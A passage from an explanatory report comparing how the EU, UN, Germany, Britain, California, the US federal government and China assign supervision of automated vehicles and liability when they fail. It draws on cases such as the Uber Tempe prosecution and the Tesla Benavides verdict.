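J3016 allows a fallback-ready user to work remotely, but the UN rules do not. The UN rules also leave remote assistance for later, so they do not settle how many vehicles one worker may help or how quickly the worker must respond. Both were problems during San Francisco's power cut. A company could have an excellent safety case for its driving software and still employ too few remote assistance workers.

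The guidance may also lead manufacturers to test with people who resemble the system's likely users, not only with engineers, as the European Commission has proposed. Company test drivers take over much faster than ordinary people, so this could change the results considerably. The guidance could be adopted in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation and UN* (2026).

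Regulation 185 is not yet in force either. The United Nations (2026) sent countries the formal notice only on 30 July, and the treaty gives them six months to object, so the earliest it can take effect is probably the end of January 2027. UN News had expected it to take effect about a month after adoption.

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, so it had to be amended before most of these countries could allow driverless cars. Since July 2022, its Article 34 bis has treated that requirement as met while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with the technical rules and the law of the country it is in. The amendment does not make the software a driver, so each country still has to decide who takes on the driver's duties.

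### Germany and Britain

Germany assigned many of those duties in 2021. A driverless vehicle there must have a technical supervisor, a person who can switch it off from outside and approve manoeuvres. If the vehicle cannot continue without breaking a traffic rule, for example by crossing a solid line to pass a parked lorry, it stops safely, proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it. The vehicle must refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger anyone. The supervisor must also contact the passengers when the vehicle enters a minimal risk condition.

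In Baum and Laux's terms, the supervisor is a gate for these manoeuvres. The law does not require the supervisor to watch the vehicle constantly, which is sensible because people do that badly. But the vehicle has to detect that it needs help, so the arrangement offers little protection against failures it does not detect.

Liability falls mostly on the vehicle's keeper (*Halter*), the person or company that runs the vehicle on its own account. The keeper must compensate people the vehicle injures, even if the keeper did nothing wrong, and must also make sure that somebody carries out the supervisor's duties. The supervisor is generally liable only for their own negligence.

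Germany has separate trial rules for remote driving, which run from December 2025 to November 2030. Newly Possible notes that someone who controls a car remotely counts as its driver and must meet requirements for licensing, fitness, workplace and communications. A worker who only approves a manoeuvre does not have a driver's legal duties.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 separates responsibility for driving from responsibility for supervision. Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, that is responsible for how it drives. A "user-in-charge" is a person in the vehicle who is in a position to drive but is not driving. While the system is on, this person is generally immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives. They keep other duties, such as insuring the vehicle, and lose the immunity if they don't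 take over when required.

If a journey has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator is responsible for detecting problems and responding to them. This responsibility comes closest to a legal duty to provide effective oversight, because it applies to an organisation that can hire staff, buy equipment and take vehicles off the road. How demanding it will be depends on licensing rules that are not yet fully in force.

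The British regime also compensates victims quickly. If an insured vehicle causes a crash while driving itself, its insurer pays the injured person and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. Separate inspectors will investigate incidents to find safety lessons, not to assign blame.

Most of the Act needs further regulations before it can take effect. The government aims to have the full regime in place in the second half of 2027. Until then, companies can apply for permits to run passenger pilots, but a permit does not make its holder an authorised self-driving entity or a licensed operator.

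### California and the federal government

California regulates the company more than the individual worker. Emergency crews must be able to reach a remote operator within 30 seconds and have that person immobilise or move the vehicle, according to CalMatters' *AB 1777* (2024). The law took effect on 1 July 2026, so keeping a dispatcher on hold for 53 minutes, as Waymo did during the power cut, would now break it. Companies must also direct their vehicles away from an area within two minutes of an official request. A manufacturer cited by police for a car's traffic violation must report the notice to the DMV, according to Fox 11 Los Angeles' *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'*.

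A second law, signed on 30 September 2026, takes effect on 1 July 2028. CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026) summarises the final version, which requires remote drivers to be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California. The company must immediately send a local technician after a crash or when an emergency official asks. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) adds that these technicians must be able to move the vehicle by hand or tow it.

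During a fleet-wide failure, the company must also tell local authorities the location and status of its vehicles. If a commercial vehicle has no manual controls, remote staff must be able to put it in neutral, move it as an official directs or switch it off. Quarterly reports to the DMV will cover technicians' response times as well as blockages and crashes.

Cities and counties can sue for up to $10,000 per vehicle if an automated vehicle blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. A car that delays an ambulance by 25 minutes would not meet that threshold, even though the delay could be fatal.

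Legislators also dropped the bill's strictest staffing rules. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes an earlier version that required one remote worker for every five passenger vehicles and required both remote assistants and remote drivers to work in the United States. Under that ratio, a fleet of 3,000 would need 600 workers on duty, compared with the roughly 70 Waymo had in February. The location requirement would also have prevented Waymo from using its workers in the Philippines for cars in California.

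A fixed ratio of staff to vehicles would make a fleet that rarely needs help pay hundreds of people to wait, and bored workers make poor supervisors. The final law requires enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. That should keep the phone lines and network from failing in a surge, but it does not ensure that enough people will be available to answer.

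The DMV made a similar choice in its April 2026 regulations, which the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) calls the most significant update since 2018. Newly Possible reports that the department dropped a plan to require individual permits for remote assistants but kept the requirements that companies train them and maintain records.

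Other states assign responsibility differently. Texas law, for example, treats the engaged driving system as the vehicle's operator, but a citation generally goes to the owner or to the company authorised to run the service. This works well enough for a robotaxi company that owns its fleet. It would be less well suited to a private owner, who could be ticketed for a turn the software chose while the owner was asleep in the back.

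No federal law specifies who must oversee a driverless car. NHTSA's powers to investigate defects, seek recalls and impose penalties apply mainly to manufacturers. In 2016 the agency accepted that the software could count as the "driver" of one Google design with no human controls, but it limited the interpretation to that design.

Legal 500 describes two newer federal initiatives. In September 2026 the Department of Transportation published a national strategy that promises rules on performance standards but creates no binding duties. A bill introduced in August, H.R. 10033, would require a 24-hour emergency hotline and standard guides for emergency crews. It would also give NHTSA two years to set minimum standards for how vehicles support those crews. Congress is unlikely to act on the bill this session.

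### China

China's new mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721:2026, applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If the fallback user of a Level 3 car does not take over, the car must bring itself to a minimal risk condition and be able to change lanes to do so. As under the UN rules, the fallback user must be in the vehicle.

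National rules for pilot schemes also provide for safety operators who monitor the vehicle and intervene when necessary. Beijing also has remote monitoring staff who can take over the driving when the platform, the vehicle or the traffic requires it. They have more power than Waymo's remote workers, but they still could not help a car that had lost its connection, as reportedly happened in Wuhan.

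Liability depends partly on local rules. In Shenzhen, if a vehicle is at fault, its driver pays for the damage, or its owner or manager does if it has no driver. Whoever pays can then claim against the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who oversees | Main powers | Who answers for a failure | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU vehicle rules | On-board or remote intervention operator | Request a stop, confirm certain manoeuvres, change the route | Manufacturer for defects; otherwise national law decides | In force |
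| UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 | Fallback user in the vehicle, for some features | Take over the driving | National law decides | Adopted, but countries have yet to apply them |
| Germany | Technical supervisor or remote driver | The supervisor approves manoeuvres or switches the vehicle off; the remote driver drives | Keeper, regardless of fault; remote driver, as any driver | In force; remote driving on trial until 2030 |
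| Britain | User-in-charge or licensed operator | The user takes over when required; the operator detects and handles problems | Self-driving entity for the driving; insurer compensates victims | Enacted; full regime planned for late 2027 |
| California | Remote drivers, remote assistants and local technicians | Drive, advise, or move the vehicle on the spot | Company, through notices, permit limits and civil penalties | Partly in force; more duties from July 2028 |
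| US federal law | No one specified for driverless cars | None specified | Manufacturer, through recalls and penalties | Performance standards still at the proposal stage |
| China | Fallback user at Level 3; safety operators in pilots | Take over or intervene | Depends partly on local rules | Pilots running; national standard applies from July 2027 |

Maritime regulators have kept the traditional role of ship's master instead of inventing new roles. The International Maritime Organization's work on a code for autonomous ships starts from the principle that every ship has a human master, who may be ashore but must be able to intervene when necessary. The organisation planned a voluntary code for 2026 and a mandatory one that would take effect in 2032. A master ashore often has more time to react than a remote driver, because collision courses in open water usually take minutes to develop.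 In a crowded harbour, the master could face the same problems of delay and limited awareness as a remote robotaxi driver.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish took the term "moral crumple zone" from the part of a car that deforms in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and its maker.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots put the aircraft into a stall and did not recover. While many accounts concentrated on the pilots' mistakes, Elish points to the automation, which had left them with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them at the worst moment.

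People in a moral crumple zone may still have done something wrong, as the pilots did when they mishandled the aircraft. The complaint is that their share of the blame exceeded their share of the control. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want to prevent the same mismatch when they say that responsibility should not exceed authority or ability.

### The prosecution of the Tempe operator

The criminal case after the 2018 Uber crash is the clearest test of this idea on the road. In March 2019 prosecutors in Yavapai County, who had taken over the case because of a conflict of interest, found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of the victim's family within two weeks of the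 crash.

The case against the operator rested on an avoidable lapse. She could have chosen to watch the road, and would probably then have had time to brake.

But Uber had much more control, and for much longer. It could have reversed its decisions about the car's braking and the size of the crew at any time in the weeks or months before the crash, whereas the operator had a few seconds to brake.

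The case therefore partly fits Elish's description. The operator could have affected the crash, but she was the only person who faced criminal charges for a failure that many people had helped to create. Criminal law makes this outcome likely. Prosecutors can show a jury a recording of one person looking down, but a company's negligence may be spread over dozens of meetings in which nobody made a decision that looks criminal on its own.

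### The Benavides verdict

A civil case can divide the blame for a crash. On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on ran past a red light and a stop sign in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph (100 km/h) while its driver reached down for a phone. 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) reports that the car hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

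In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. Its share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

The driver could have prevented the crash by watching the road. At that speed, a driver who responds within one second and brakes hard needs about 83 metres to stop. He was also pressing the accelerator, which overrides Autopilot's speed control. But Tesla decided which roads Autopilot would work on and how closely the car monitored its drivers. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should not have let Autopilot run on a road like that one.

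Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, blaming the fatal crash on the driver's recklessness rather than a defect (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The plaintiffs reply that the jury heard enough evidence to find that there was a defect and that Tesla had misled the driver about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

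A manufacturers' association supporting Tesla argues that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving, according to *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict* (Kang, 2026). This argument is weaker because carmakers have some influence over how recklessly people use their products. A car can be designed not to steer for someone who isn't watching the road, and Tesla's later recall added attention checks through a software update.

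The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to throw out the verdict, or at least cap the punitive damages at three times the compensation. If the court based that cap on Tesla's $43 million share, the punitive damages would fall to about $129 million and the total to about $172 million. The attorneys general say excessive damages discourage useful innovation. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers argues that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Both claims are hard to test with one verdict.

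A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can reintroduce it. If the court upholds the verdict and such a law then passes, the case could become an exception.

### Whether liability falls on those with control

Legal responsibility is least well matched to the driver's ability to prevent a crash in Level 2 cars. The version of UN Regulation 171 at EUR-Lex states that these systems transfer none of the driver's responsibility for control. A driver who has two seconds to catch a silent failure therefore has the same formal responsibility as one who has ten, although only the driver with ten seconds has a realistic chance of preventing a crash. A product liability claim can correct this, but slowly. The Florida case is still in the courts more than seven years after the crash.

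Level 3 rules assign responsibility better while the system is driving. British law will protect the user-in-charge, and French law already relieves the driver of some responsibility for manoeuvres the system performs. Responsibility is harder to assign just after a takeover. Someone who grabs the wheel after two seconds is legally driving again, but may need another half a minute to steer steadily. Courts will have to decide how much to expect of a driver during that time.

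For driverless fleets, liability mostly falls on the company, which chooses the software, the streets and the number of remote workers. In Austin, a remote worker gave the wrong answer about the school bus, but Waymo had designed the question, trained the worker and made the car act on the reply. It is reasonable to hold the company responsible for those choices. The worker can still lose their job, however, so a company can create a moral crumple zone internally, where outsiders cannot see it.

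The Cruise case shows that a company can be punished after a crash without having to answer for how its car drove. Cruise's federal penalty and criminal fine were for what it reported about the crash, not for building a car that moved off with a woman underneath it. California's suspension of its permit did more to address the driving, because it took the cars off the road.

Strict liability and direct payment by insurers avoid some of these arguments. A German victim can claim from the keeper, and a British one will be able to claim from the insurer, without proving who could have braked. This is a good way to pay for injuries, but if insurance absorbs the cost, a company has little reason to improve oversight. Regulators still need to find out who could have changed the outcome, and they need the power to restrict the fleet if nobody could have.
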